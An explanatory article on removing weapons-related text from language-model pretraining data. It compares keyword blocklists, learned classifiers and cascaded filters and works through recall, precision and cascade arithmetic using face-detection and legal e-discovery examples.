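# Keyword blocklists, learned classifiers and cascaded filters for removing hazardous text from pretraining data

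## How a filter decides which documents to remove

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first phase of training, when it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text called the corpus. Much of the corpus comes from web pages, and a small part of it contains knowledge that would help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Pretraining data filtering means finding these hazardous documents and removing them before training starts. The filter's designers define what counts as hazardous, so two teams could disagree about which articles in the same virology journal to remove.

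The alternatives to filtering act after pretraining. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen its inputs and outputs, or try to delete the knowledge, which is called unlearning. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, review these methods and conclude that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Users can get around refusals with specially written prompts, and a few steps of further training on harmful text (adversarial fine-tuning) defeat current unlearning methods. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, add that it can be hard for unlearning to remove harmful content without damaging other abilities. Filtering seems to last longer. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language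 Models* (2026), earlier experiments show that an attacker needs orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo it. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. However, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt supplied it.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 409,935,485 documents, about 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A person who spent one minute on each document would need 6.8 million hours, or roughly 3,400 working years. Software therefore has to make nearly all the decisions, and small differences in the compute used per document add up to a large difference over 400 million documents.

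### WMDP, a stand-in for the hazardous knowledge

To check whether a filter worked, researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge that is safe to publish. For this purpose, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Each question covers a precursor, neighbour or component of hazardous knowledge, and experts removed the questions they judged sensitive. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check whether the public questions were a good proxy for the sensitive ones, they tested two models on 122 of the withheld biology questions. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public ones.

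The WMDP benchmark has weak points. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. They also trained their filter partly on the papers that Li and colleagues had used to write questions, so the filter and the test share a definition of hazard. A WMDP score also measures the trained model, so a lower score after filtering suggests that the filter removed something the questions depend on, but it doesn't show how many hazardous documents remain.

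### From document to decision

The oldest and simplest filter is a blocklist, a list of terms. The program searches the document for every term and applies a rule to the matches. O'Brien and colleagues flag a document that contains two or more listed terms, while Chen and colleagues measure density, the share of the text made up of listed names. A long textbook will reach almost any fixed count by accident, whereas a density rule can miss a single hazardous page in a long document. Neither rule takes meaning into account, so a blocklist flags both a news report on an outbreak and a laboratory protocol if they contain the same three terms. It also misses a dangerous text that contains none of the terms because it uses synonyms or is in another language. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse such methods, similarly states that keyword matching suits specific facts and events,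 while removing an abstract concept requires a model.

FastText, a classifier from Facebook's research laboratory, replaces the yes-or-no list with learned weights. As Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe it, every word has a vector, a row of numbers that training adjusts, and so can every pair of adjacent words. The program averages the vectors of all the words and pairs in a document and passes the average to a linear classifier, which returns a probability for each class:

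$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(BAx)$$

Here *x* holds the document's normalised word and pair counts, *A* is the table of vectors and *B* holds the classifier's weights. Only the pairs preserve any word order. Each word enters the average as often as it occurs, as *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) explains, so the harmless words on a page can outweigh a suspicious term. This can help the classifier keep a hospital leaflet that a blocklist might remove, but it can also make the classifier miss a short hazardous passage, since 200 words in a document of 20,000 make up 1% of the average.

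A neural network can compute a vector for a text as a whole, an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar content lie close together even if they share few words. The most direct use is to store the embeddings of some known hazardous texts and flag any document that comes too close to one of them. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

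$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

A filter that removes documents similar to stored hazardous texts needs no harmless examples, but without them it can easily mistake a similar subject for a similar hazard. It may place the history of an arms-control treaty close to a weapons manual, and it misses hazardous text unlike any of the stored examples. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) tested a related method that instead removes whatever does not resemble good-quality text. The version trained on Wikipedia removed 15% of sentences but missed 93.5% of the harmful ones.

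An embedding classifier learns the boundary from examples on both sides. It takes the embedding *e* and computes a score, in the simplest case

$$s = \sigma(w \cdot e + b)$$

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets only *w* and *b* and leaves the network that produced the embedding frozen. With so few numbers to learn, the classifier can manage with comparatively few labels, and developers can reuse the same stored embeddings for another classifier later. The frozen network also sets the limit. If its embeddings do not separate a text on the symptoms of a poison from a text on its manufacture, nothing placed on top will. (Usage varies: the "embedding-based" classifier in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), trained on 10,000 annotated examples, is strictly a fine-tuned one, because its developers retrained the embedding model too.)

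Fine-tuning removes that limit by adjusting the network's own weights on the labelled documents. O'Brien and colleagues did this with ModernBERT-Large, an encoder, which is a language model that produces representations of a text instead of continuing it. An encoder represents each word using the words around it, so it can in principle tell a warning from an instruction. ModernBERT takes in at most 8,192 tokens, so O'Brien and colleagues cut longer documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold. One hazardous page can therefore get a long textbook flagged, but a long harmless document also has more chances to be flagged by mistake. A fine-tuned classifier's errors typically come from its labelled examples. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples in *Deep Ignorance* were scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained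 on them would do poorly on lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions.

The last kind, a prompted classifier, is a general language model with written instructions. Chen and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a set of rules on weapons content and asked it to flag violations. *Safety Pretraining* used Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, to give each text a safety score. The instructions can state fine distinctions directly, and nobody has to label thousands of documents first. Errors arise in cases the instructions don't cover, and Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is too nuanced for a simple prompt to capture.

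| Filter | What the decision rests on | Labelled examples needed | Rough cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Listed terms, by count or density | None to run it; hazardous texts help in compiling the list | Lowest: text lookup on ordinary processors |
| fastText | Words and adjacent pairs, averaged | Hazardous and harmless | Very low: ordinary processors |
| Similarity to known texts | Overall content | Hazardous only | One pass through an embedding model, plus comparisons |
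| Embedding classifier | Overall content | Hazardous and harmless, comparatively few | One pass through an embedding model |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Words in context | Hazardous and harmless, often many thousands | One pass through a small language model |
| Prompted language model | Words in context, against written criteria | None to run it; some to check it | Highest: one pass through a large model |

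Comparing a classifier's compute with that of a training run gives the last column a scale. A neural network performs about two operations per parameter for every token it reads. A classifier with 400 million parameters would therefore need 4 × 10²⁰ operations to read 500 billion tokens, or 1.3% of the 3.14 × 10²² that O'Brien and colleagues spent on training one model. A 7-billion-parameter classifier would need 22%, and a 70-billion-parameter classifier would need more than twice the compute of the training run. These percentages fall when the model being trained is larger, because reading the same corpus takes the same compute. Still, Chen and colleagues judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to run over a whole corpus. By their account, FastText was orders of magnitude cheaper than even the small model they fine-tuned.

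### Threshold, recall, precision and F1

Most of these filters give each document a score, and a blocklist's count of matched terms can serve as one. The filter flags every document that scores above a set threshold. This sorts documents into four groups: hazardous and flagged (a true positive, TP), harmless and flagged (a false positive, FP), hazardous and not flagged (a false negative, FN), and harmless and not flagged. Three standard measures use the counts of documents in these groups.

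$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of all hazardous documents that the filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that are hazardous. F1, their harmonic mean, stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a good F1 by removing every document.

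Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Rathi and Radford set their threshold where F1 was highest on documents held back from training, which they considered the fairest balance. This is a reasonable default for a research comparison, but it ignores how much harm each kind of error does. *DETER* (2026) distinguishes their effects, noting that a false negative leaves a document from the forget domain (the knowledge the model should lack) available for ordinary pretraining, while a false positive removes useful text from the retain domain (the knowledge it should keep). Rathi and Radford warn that a model that learns efficiently may need only a few mislabelled examples to pick up a subject. If that holds for weapons knowledge, a developer has reason to set the threshold below the one that maximises F1 and accept the extra false positives.

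### What rarity does to precision

False positives can remove a lot of harmless text. Suppose a corpus holds 400 million documents, of which 400,000, or one in a thousand, are hazardous. A blocklist with 95% recall that also flags 8% of the harmless documents would remove 380,000 hazardous documents and about 32 million harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 380,000 | 31,968,000 | 32,348,000 |
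| Not flagged | 20,000 | 367,632,000 | 367,652,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 399,600,000 | 400,000,000 |

The list flags 32,348,000 documents, of which 380,000 are hazardous, so its precision is about 1.2%. It misses another 20,000 hazardous documents, and its F1 is 0.023.

Nothing is wrong with the list as such. The low precision comes from the rarity of what it is looking for, as a general formula makes plain. With recall *r*, a false-positive rate *f* (the share of harmless documents flagged) and a hazardous share π,

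$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

On a test set that is half hazardous, the same list would have a precision of 92%. Precision on a labelled test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a corpus unless one knows what share of each is hazardous. In O'Brien and colleagues' test set, 10,809 of 30,330 documents, about 36%, were hazardous, which is surely a far larger share than on the open web. The list would have to cut its false-positive rate from 8% to just under 0.1% to reach even 50% precision in the invented corpus at the same recall. A list of words is unlikely to achieve that, because the harmless documents it flags use the same vocabulary as the hazardous ones.

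Recall is harder to check than precision. A developer can estimate precision by reading a few hundred flagged documents. But the hazardous documents that the blocklist missed make up only about one in 18,000 of the 368 million it passed, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would more likely than not find none. The example assumes 95% recall. In practice, a developer has to estimate recall from labelled documents, and the estimate becomes less reliable the less those documents resemble the corpus.

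Removing all 32 million flagged documents would discard 8% of the harmless text, probably with the heaviest losses in biology and medicine. The alternative is to run a fine-tuned classifier on the flagged documents as a second stage. The classifier would need a lot of compute to process all 400 million documents, but the blocklist has already cleared 92% of them using very little. Among the 32 million that remain, one in 85 is hazardous, compared with one in a thousand in the full corpus. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless documents in this group, about 320,000 false positives would remain instead of 32 million. That rate may be optimistic, since these are the harmless documents that look most like hazardous ones. The second stage also cannot catch the 20,000 hazardous documents that the blocklist missed, and any hazardous document that it clears by mistake goes back into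 the corpus.

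## How recall multiplies across stages: the face-detection cascade

In a cascade, a filter that needs little compute passes whatever it flags to one that needs more, and the developer removes only what both flag. The best-known example is from computer vision: *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that finds faces in photographs. The program moves a small square window across the picture, repeats this at several sizes, and decides at each position whether the window contains a face. The test set of 130 photographs held 507 faces and produced 75,081,800 windows, or roughly one face for every 148,000 windows. Faces are far rarer in those windows than hazardous documents are in the previous section's invented corpus.

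The program judges a window by simple features that compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. One feature relies on the eyes usually being darker than the upper cheeks. A learning algorithm, AdaBoost, picks useful features and combines them in a weighted vote. A single classifier with 200 features found 95% of faces and wrongly flagged one window in 14,084. At that rate, scanning 75 million windows for 507 faces would produce more than 5,000 false alarms. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds to scan a small image, and adding features to make it more accurate would have made it slower.

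Viola and Jones put a very small classifier first, which used two features and needed about 60 processor instructions per window. They lowered its threshold until it kept every face in a validation set, and at that setting it passed only 40% of the windows without faces. Each later stage generally used more features than the one before, and a window that failed any stage was rejected without further processing.

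The finished detector had 38 stages and 6,061 features, but it computed only about 10 of them for the average window. It processed 15 images a second on an ordinary desktop computer of the time, about 15 times faster than the detector of Rowley, Baluja and Kanade, which was widely considered the fastest. Some of that speed came from a quick way of adding up pixels, so the comparison overstates what the cascade contributed. *Robust Real-Time Face Detection* (Viola and Jones, 2004) reports a cleaner test, comparing a single classifier of 200 features with a cascade of ten classifiers of 20 features each. The cascade was nearly ten times faster, with little difference in accuracy.

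### The design rule

The designer of such a cascade first chooses the smallest share of faces that each stage must keep, the largest share of non-faces that it may pass, and a target for the cascade's overall false-alarm rate. AdaBoost then adds features to the first stage, and after each addition the designer lowers the threshold until the stage keeps enough faces on a validation set. The stage is finished once it also rejects enough non-faces. If the whole cascade still gives too many false alarms, the designer runs it over pictures without faces and uses the windows it wrongly passes to train another stage.

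The overall rates follow by multiplication. If stage *i* keeps a share *d*ᵢ of the faces that reach it and passes a share *f*ᵢ of the non-faces that reach it, then a cascade of *K* stages has a detection rate *D* (its recall) and a false-positive rate *F* of

$$D = \prod_{i=1}^{K} d_i \qquad F = \prod_{i=1}^{K} f_i$$

Viola and Jones give the example of ten stages that each keep 99% of faces and pass 30% of non-faces. The cascade keeps 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, of the faces and passes 0.30¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, of the non-faces. Ten stages in a row are very selective, even though a single classifier that passes 30% of non-faces would be useless by itself. But every stage must have extremely high recall. Thirty-eight stages at 99% would keep only 68% of faces, and to keep 90% they would have to average 99.7%.

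Several overlapping windows usually cover the same face, so the program still finds the face if one window fails and its neighbour passes, whereas a document goes through a blocklist only once.

### Two stages, and why the second recall is easy to get wrong

Most text filters have two or three stages, so the two-stage case is worth deriving. Consider only the hazardous documents. Let *r*₁ be the share that the first filter flags, and let *r*₂|₁ be the share of those flagged documents that the second filter also flags. The recall of the cascade is then

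$$R = r_1 \times r_{2|1}$$

This is exact and requires no assumption about how the two filters are related. It also means that *R* can never exceed *r*₁. If a blocklist misses 5% of hazardous documents, even a perfect language model placed behind it cannot bring recall above 95%. Viola and Jones ran into this limit when they plotted their detector's performance. Lowering the last stage's threshold found more faces until that stage passed everything. To find more, they had to loosen the stage before it.

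Developers usually have *r*₂, the recall of the second filter on its own test set, rather than *r*₂|₁. *r*₂ doesn't determine *r*₂|₁, because the test set may contain hazardous documents that the blocklist would never have passed on. Suppose the test set holds 100 hazardous documents, of which the blocklist flags 95 and the classifier flags 90, so *r*₂ is 90%. If the classifier's ten misses include all five of the blocklist's misses, the classifier misses only five of the 95 documents it would receive, and *r*₂|₁ is 94.7%. If the classifier instead catches all five that the blocklist misses, all ten of its misses fall among the 95, and *r*₂|₁ is 89.5%.

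A test set can also overstate a cascade's recall. If a developer collected the hazardous examples by searching for the blocklist's terms, the blocklist would send all of them on to the classifier, and the cascade would appear to have the recall of the classifier alone. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares four systems that filter text with language models, describes the same problem in database searches over pairs of documents. A first step that takes little compute picks candidate pairs. Whoever later sets the thresholds can't see the true matches this step dropped unless the labelled sample also covers the pairs it rejected. True matches are rare among the rejected pairs, so the sample has to be large.

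### Bounds when nobody knows how the misses overlap

A developer who knows *r*₁ and *r*₂ but not the overlap can still bound the recall of the cascade:

$$\max(0,\; r_1 + r_2 - 1) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(r_1, r_2)$$

The lower bound applies when the two filters miss entirely different documents, so that their misses add up. The upper bound applies when the filter with fewer misses misses only documents that the other also misses. With recalls of 95% and 90%, the cascade removes between 85% and 90% of the hazardous documents. If the errors are independent, meaning that a hazardous document the blocklist misses is as likely as any other hazardous document to escape the classifier, the cascade's recall is the product of the two recalls, 85.5%. That is close to the worst case because two small sets of misses overlap little by chance.

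The interval is narrow enough to be useful for good filters, but it gives a developer very little information about weak ones, since recalls of 60% and 50% allow a combined recall anywhere from 10% to 50%.

Text filters probably don't make independent errors, since the same documents are likely to be hard for all of them to classify. A short set of instructions that uses code names for its materials could get past both a word list and a classifier. Viola and Jones saw correlated errors even among detectors they had trained separately. They ran three similar face detectors and took the majority vote. At 10 false detections on the test set, voting raised the share of faces found from 76.1% to 81.1%, but at 167 it made almost no difference (93.9% for one detector and 93.7% for three). They thought the gain would have been larger if the detectors had been more independent.

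Shared misses help a cascade's recall, because a document that both filters would miss is lost only once. Shared false alarms hurt its precision, because the second filter doesn't correct the first one's mistakes. Viola and Jones report that windows that pass the early stages are harder than typical ones, so later stages have higher false-positive rates at a given detection rate. The same probably holds for the harmless documents that a blocklist flags.

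### Cascade against parallel flagging

The alternative is parallel flagging, in which the developer removes a document if either filter flags it. A hazardous document now survives only if both filters miss it. With independent errors the recall is

$$R_{\text{parallel}} = 1 - (1 - r_1)(1 - r_2)$$

and without that assumption it lies between the larger of the two recalls and their sum, capped at 100%. Shared misses now do harm, since they are the only documents that get through. The two arrangements are tied together by a simple identity: for the same pair of filters at the same thresholds, the recall of the cascade plus the recall of parallel flagging always equals *r*₁ + *r*₂. Any overlap in the misses that helps one therefore hurts the other by the same amount.

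A cascade produces fewer false alarms than parallel filters because it removes a harmless document only when both filters flag it. In parallel, one flag is enough, so the total is the sum of the two filters' false alarms minus the harmless documents that both flag.

The invented corpus of 400 million documents, 400,000 of them hazardous, illustrates the difference. The blocklist has 95% recall and flags 8% of harmless documents. The classifier that follows it has 90% recall and wrongly flags 2% of harmless documents, rather than the 1% assumed earlier. If their errors are independent, the possible arrangements compare as follows.

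| Arrangement | Recall | Hazardous documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision | Documents the classifier must process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 95% | 20,000 | 32.0 million | 1.2% | None |
| Classifier alone | 90% | 40,000 | 8.0 million | 4.3% | 400 million |
| Cascade | 85.5% | 58,000 | 0.64 million | 35% | 32 million |
| Parallel flagging | 99.5% | 2,000 | 39.3 million | 1.0% | 368 million |

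The blocklist passes 380,000 hazardous documents to the classifier, which flags 342,000 and clears 38,000. Adding the 20,000 that the blocklist missed brings the total missed to 58,000, nearly three times as many as the blocklist misses on its own. But the cascade discards about 640,000 harmless documents, down from 32 million with the blocklist alone. Parallel flagging leaves only 2,000 hazardous documents in the corpus but discards almost a tenth of the harmless ones.

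The cascade also uses less compute. In parallel, the classifier can skip only the documents that the blocklist has already removed, while in the cascade it processes only the 8% of the corpus that the blocklist flags. For the 7-billion-parameter classifier of the previous section, this reduces the compute from 22% of a training run's total to about 1.8%, if flagged documents are of average length. A blocklist that counts terms tends to flag long documents, so the true figure would be higher.

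Depending on how the two filters' errors are correlated, the cascade misses between 40,000 and 60,000 hazardous documents. The number of harmless documents it removes is much less certain. The 2% in the table has to hold for the harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. If the developer measured it on random harmless documents instead, the classifier would flag 8 million across the whole corpus, and in the worst case all 8 million would also contain the listed terms. Precision would then be 4% instead of 35%. Correlated errors mainly threaten the recall of parallel flagging: if the classifier also missed every document that the blocklist missed, 20,000 hazardous documents would remain instead of 2,000.

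The better arrangement depends on the developer's needs. Parallel flagging suits a developer who worries about every hazardous document that gets through and can give up a tenth of the corpus, or who applies it only to sources that add little to the model. A cascade is better for a developer who needs the harmless biology text and can tolerate missing tens of thousands of hazardous documents.

### Setting the stages

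The usual advice is to have the first stage pass on documents very permissively, because the next stage can clear a harmless document but cannot recover a hazardous one that never reached it. Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that machine learning algorithms are not typically designed for extremely high detection rates, since they minimise the total number of errors. A first stage trained normally and used at its default threshold will therefore tend to pass on too few documents.

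Search engines also use cascades, to narrow a huge collection down to a page of results. *Adaptive Neural Ranking Framework* (2023) formalizes the same advice as the "stage recall complete condition". If every stage keeps all the items that belong in the final result, the cascade can be optimal even when early stages put them in the wrong order. For a hazard filter, the items to keep are all the hazardous documents, which is harder than keeping ten good search results.

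However, a more permissive blocklist sends more harmless documents to the classifier, which then wrongly removes more of them. Suppose that in the invented corpus a shorter match rule raises the blocklist's recall from 95% to 99% but makes it flag 20% of harmless documents. With the classifier unchanged, the cascade now removes 89.1% of the hazardous documents, 14,400 more than before. The classifier has to process 80 million documents instead of 32 million, and the harmless losses rise from 640,000 to 1.6 million. The developer could reach the same recall by keeping the original blocklist and lowering the classifier's threshold until it catches 93.8% of the hazardous documents it receives. This takes less compute, and it is the better choice if the classifier wrongly flags less than 5% of the harmless documents it receives. (The looser blocklist's harmless losses might be a little lower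 than 1.6 million, because documents with only one listed term are probably easier for the classifier to clear.) But with the original blocklist, the cascade's recall can't exceed 95% at any classifier threshold, so a developer who wants 97% has to loosen the blocklist.

The right threshold for each stage depends on the threshold of the other. It is therefore sensible to set a target for the recall of the whole cascade, then look for the pair of thresholds that meets it with the least harm to everything else. The full version of this problem also involves choosing the number of stages and the features in each. Viola and Jones called it "tremendously difficult" and settled for fixed targets per stage.

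Researchers in search ranking have since made progress on this problem. *Optimizing Compound Retrieval Systems* (2025) recounts that Wang and colleagues optimised the structure and parameters of a search cascade, and that Gallagher and colleagues extended this to the ranking models inside it. The obstacle is that dropping a document is a yes-or-no step, which gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) describes the solution of replacing that step with a smooth curve, so that ordinary training can adjust all the stages towards the final result. Many companies still tune stages separately. One reason, according to *Full Stage Learning to Rank* (2024), is that different teams often manage different stages.

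Joint tuning is not especially hard with two stages and a fixed set of models. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does it for a text filter that runs a small language model on extracts, then on the full document, and sends unresolved documents to a large model. The method stores the small model's scores and tests up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds against a labelled sample without running that model again. A developer of a hazard filter could do the same, as long as both filters score the entire sample, including the documents that the blocklist would have rejected.

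Their target would need to change, though, because He and colleagues guarantee accuracy, the share of documents on which the cascade agrees with the large model. In the invented corpus, a filter that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. In their own tests on a task with rare positives, the system reached 90.7% accuracy but an F1 averaged over the two classes of only 0.594. Hou and colleagues found that the F1 scores of the systems they compared differed by more than 20 percentage points when one document in ten was positive, and by less than 3 when nine in ten were. A recall target avoids this problem. But according to *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025), a cutoff chosen on a validation set does not guarantee recall, so the developer has to label a sample of the actual collection. Since a random sample would contain very few positives, *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using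 Proxies* (2020) samples high-scoring documents more often and corrects for this in the estimate.

Thresholds also do not transfer well. Hou and colleagues found that the cheap models were overconfident and that their scores meant different things on different collections, so each new collection and question needed fresh thresholds. Pairing one system's cheap model with another system's method of setting thresholds raised the share of runs that met the accuracy target from 85% to 96%, with about the same savings. A third, more cautious method raised it to 99% but cut the share of documents that could skip the large model from 51% to 21%. One of the four systems cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as running the large model on every document, because designing the cascade took so many model calls. Their collections held at most 90,000 documents, and a fixed design cost would matter far less over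 400 million documents.

The choice of training examples matters as much as the thresholds. Viola and Jones trained each stage on the mistakes of the stages before it, so the last stages trained on only a few thousand windows drawn from hundreds of millions. For text, this means the classifier's training data should include harmless documents that the blocklist flagged. A classifier trained to separate weapons manuals from random web pages will mostly learn to recognise the subject, which the blocklist already does.

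## Keyword culling before machine review in lawsuits

In a US civil lawsuit, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery. A large company may hold millions of emails and reports, so its lawyers often search them for keywords, set aside everything that doesn't match, and use a learned classifier to choose which of the remaining documents human reviewers will read. This cascade has the same design as a blocklist followed by a classifier, except that the lawyers hand over the documents both stages select, whereas a data filter removes them.

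Lawyers call the second stage predictive coding or technology-assisted review. A 2025 tutorial at ICAIL, a conference on AI and law, described its use in discovery as a multi-billion dollar industry. The opposing side has a strong incentive to ask what the keywords missed, which is partly why these losses have long been measured.

### What the lawyers believed they had found

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested keyword search on just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, that lawyers were using to defend a large company in court. The software, IBM's STAIRS, could search the full text for any combination of words. Two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for revised searches. A search ended only when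 the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. For most requests less than 2% of the collection was relevant, so a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. They instead took random samples from parts of the unretrieved documents that they expected to be rich in relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing where they came from. Over the 40 requests measured, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are maximums because they don't count relevant documents outside the sampled parts. Precision averaged 79%, so while searching the lawyers saw mostly relevant documents and could not see the ones they had missed.

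The searches failed mainly because the documents used other words. The lawyers searched for "accident", but people who were involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". Documents written before the accident did not mention it. One request concerned "trap correction", which other documents called the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". Blair and Maron traced these alternative names for more than 40 hours and stopped only because they ran out of time. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. The searches also missed documents with misspelled terms and documents that listed girders and beams without using the phrase "steel quantity". The lawyers knew the case better than the paralegals,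 but this didn't clearly help. When the lawyers repeated five of the requests themselves, their recall averaged 15.2% against the paralegals' 10.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The searchers also had to keep the results short enough to read. Many single terms matched over 10,000 documents, so the searchers required several terms at once, and every added term excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron give the example of a five-term search in which the searcher thinks of each term with probability 0.7 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. If all ten events are independent, the search finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents.

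A hazard blocklist faces less of this pressure. A classifier processes the documents the blocklist flags, so the list can be long, and a document is far more likely to match a rule that requires any two of its terms than one that requires five particular terms. Scientists also name organisms and chemicals more consistently than office workers name an accident. The 20% is therefore a poor estimate of a blocklist's recall. The lawyers' misplaced confidence is more relevant, because a developer who checks a blocklist by reading what it flagged also doesn't see what it missed.

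### Keywords, reviewers and classifiers at TREC

From 2006 to 2011 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology compared legal search methods in the Legal Track of TREC, its yearly evaluation of search technology. Grossman and Cormack (2020) report in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that the track's keyword searches had an average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008.

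Better measurement may account for much of the drop after 2006. TREC had traditionally judged only the documents that competing systems ranked near the top and assumed that the rest were irrelevant. According to the guidelines of TREC (2007), an analysis of the 2006 results found that assessors had judged less than 20% of the relevant documents on average. If the count leaves out relevant documents that the keywords also missed, recall looks higher than it is. The organisers sampled much deeper in 2007, but TREC warned that some estimates might be no more accurate than one based on five sample points. The averages are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any one request.

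Low recall also does not prove that another method would have done better with the same number of documents. Tomlinson (2008) entered several alternatives in the 2007 comparison, including searches that ranked documents by their similarity to the request. When each was limited to the number of documents the keyword query matched, none had a higher average recall than that query.

The best-known evidence for machine-assisted review comes from 2009. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) compared two machine-assisted teams with human reviewers on five requests, using 836,165 emails and attachments from the energy company Enron. The University of Waterloo's team searched the collection, trained a classifier on its own judgments, and read documents in order of score. The company H5 wrote many narrow queries and refined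 them against samples. The two teams read between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection per request.

| Average over five requests | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-assisted review | 76.7% | 84.7% | 80.0% |
| Manual review | 59.3% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The differences in precision and F1 were statistically significant, but the difference in recall was not. H5's result is relevant to anyone who compiles blocklists because its system consisted of written queries and reached 76% recall at 84% precision. Reaching those figures took seven to eight weeks and 20,000 sampled documents for a single request.

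These figures show what the best teams could do. Grossman and Cormack picked two of the eleven teams because they were the most likely to beat manual review, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. In their 2020 chapter, they acknowledge that most of the machine-assisted methods at TREC gave inferior results. In the 2008 round, the best of four teams on one request reached 62% recall, according to *The Legal Implications of What Science Says About Recall* (2012), from the lawyers' blog e-Discovery Team. The keyword and machine-assisted figures also come from different collections, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of a classifier.

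The manual reviewers' mistakes matter for hazard filters too, since these filters are usually judged against human labels. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had marked as irrelevant. They classed 65% as plain errors and only 4% as debatable. In response to a request about destroying documents, for example, one reviewer had rejected an email whose author planned to be shredding until 11 o'clock.

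### The Biomet dispute

Hundreds of plaintiffs sued Biomet over its hip implants, and in 2013 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana had to decide whether the company could filter documents by keyword before applying a classifier. The court's 18 April order in *In re Biomet M2a Magnum Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* describes the procedure. Biomet used a keyword search to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, and removing duplicates left 2.5 million. Contract attorneys then labelled a sample of these to train predictive coding software, which identified the documents to review and produce.

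Biomet also took random samples to check the keywords. At 99% confidence, between 0.55% and 1.33% of the documents that the keywords rejected were relevant, as were between 1.37% and 2.47% of the original collection. A loss of about 1% sounds negligible, but it applies to 15.6 million rejected documents, and relevant documents were rare everywhere. The share of relevant documents lost to the keywords is

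$$\text{share lost} = \frac{15.6 \times p_{\text{rejected}}}{19.5 \times p_{\text{all}}}$$

where the two *p*s are the relevant shares of the rejected documents and of the whole collection.

| | Smallest loss | Midpoints of both ranges | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents in the collection | 481,650 | 374,400 | 267,150 |
| Relevant documents rejected by the keywords | 85,800 | 146,640 | 207,480 |
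| Share lost | 18% | 39% | 78% |
| Recall of the keywords | 82% | 61% | 22% |

Backstop LLP's *Federal court approves pre-predictive coding keyword filtration based on faulty math* (2013) calculated the two outer cases. Backstop sold predictive coding, so it had a commercial interest in the question, but its arithmetic is right. Both cases are improbable because each combines opposite ends of two 99% ranges. If the samples were independent, a rough calculation gives the keywords a recall between 43% and 73%, with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack estimated about 60% in 2020. By the product rule for cascades, predictive coding with 75% recall would reduce overall recall to about 46%, before counting any mistakes by the human reviewers.

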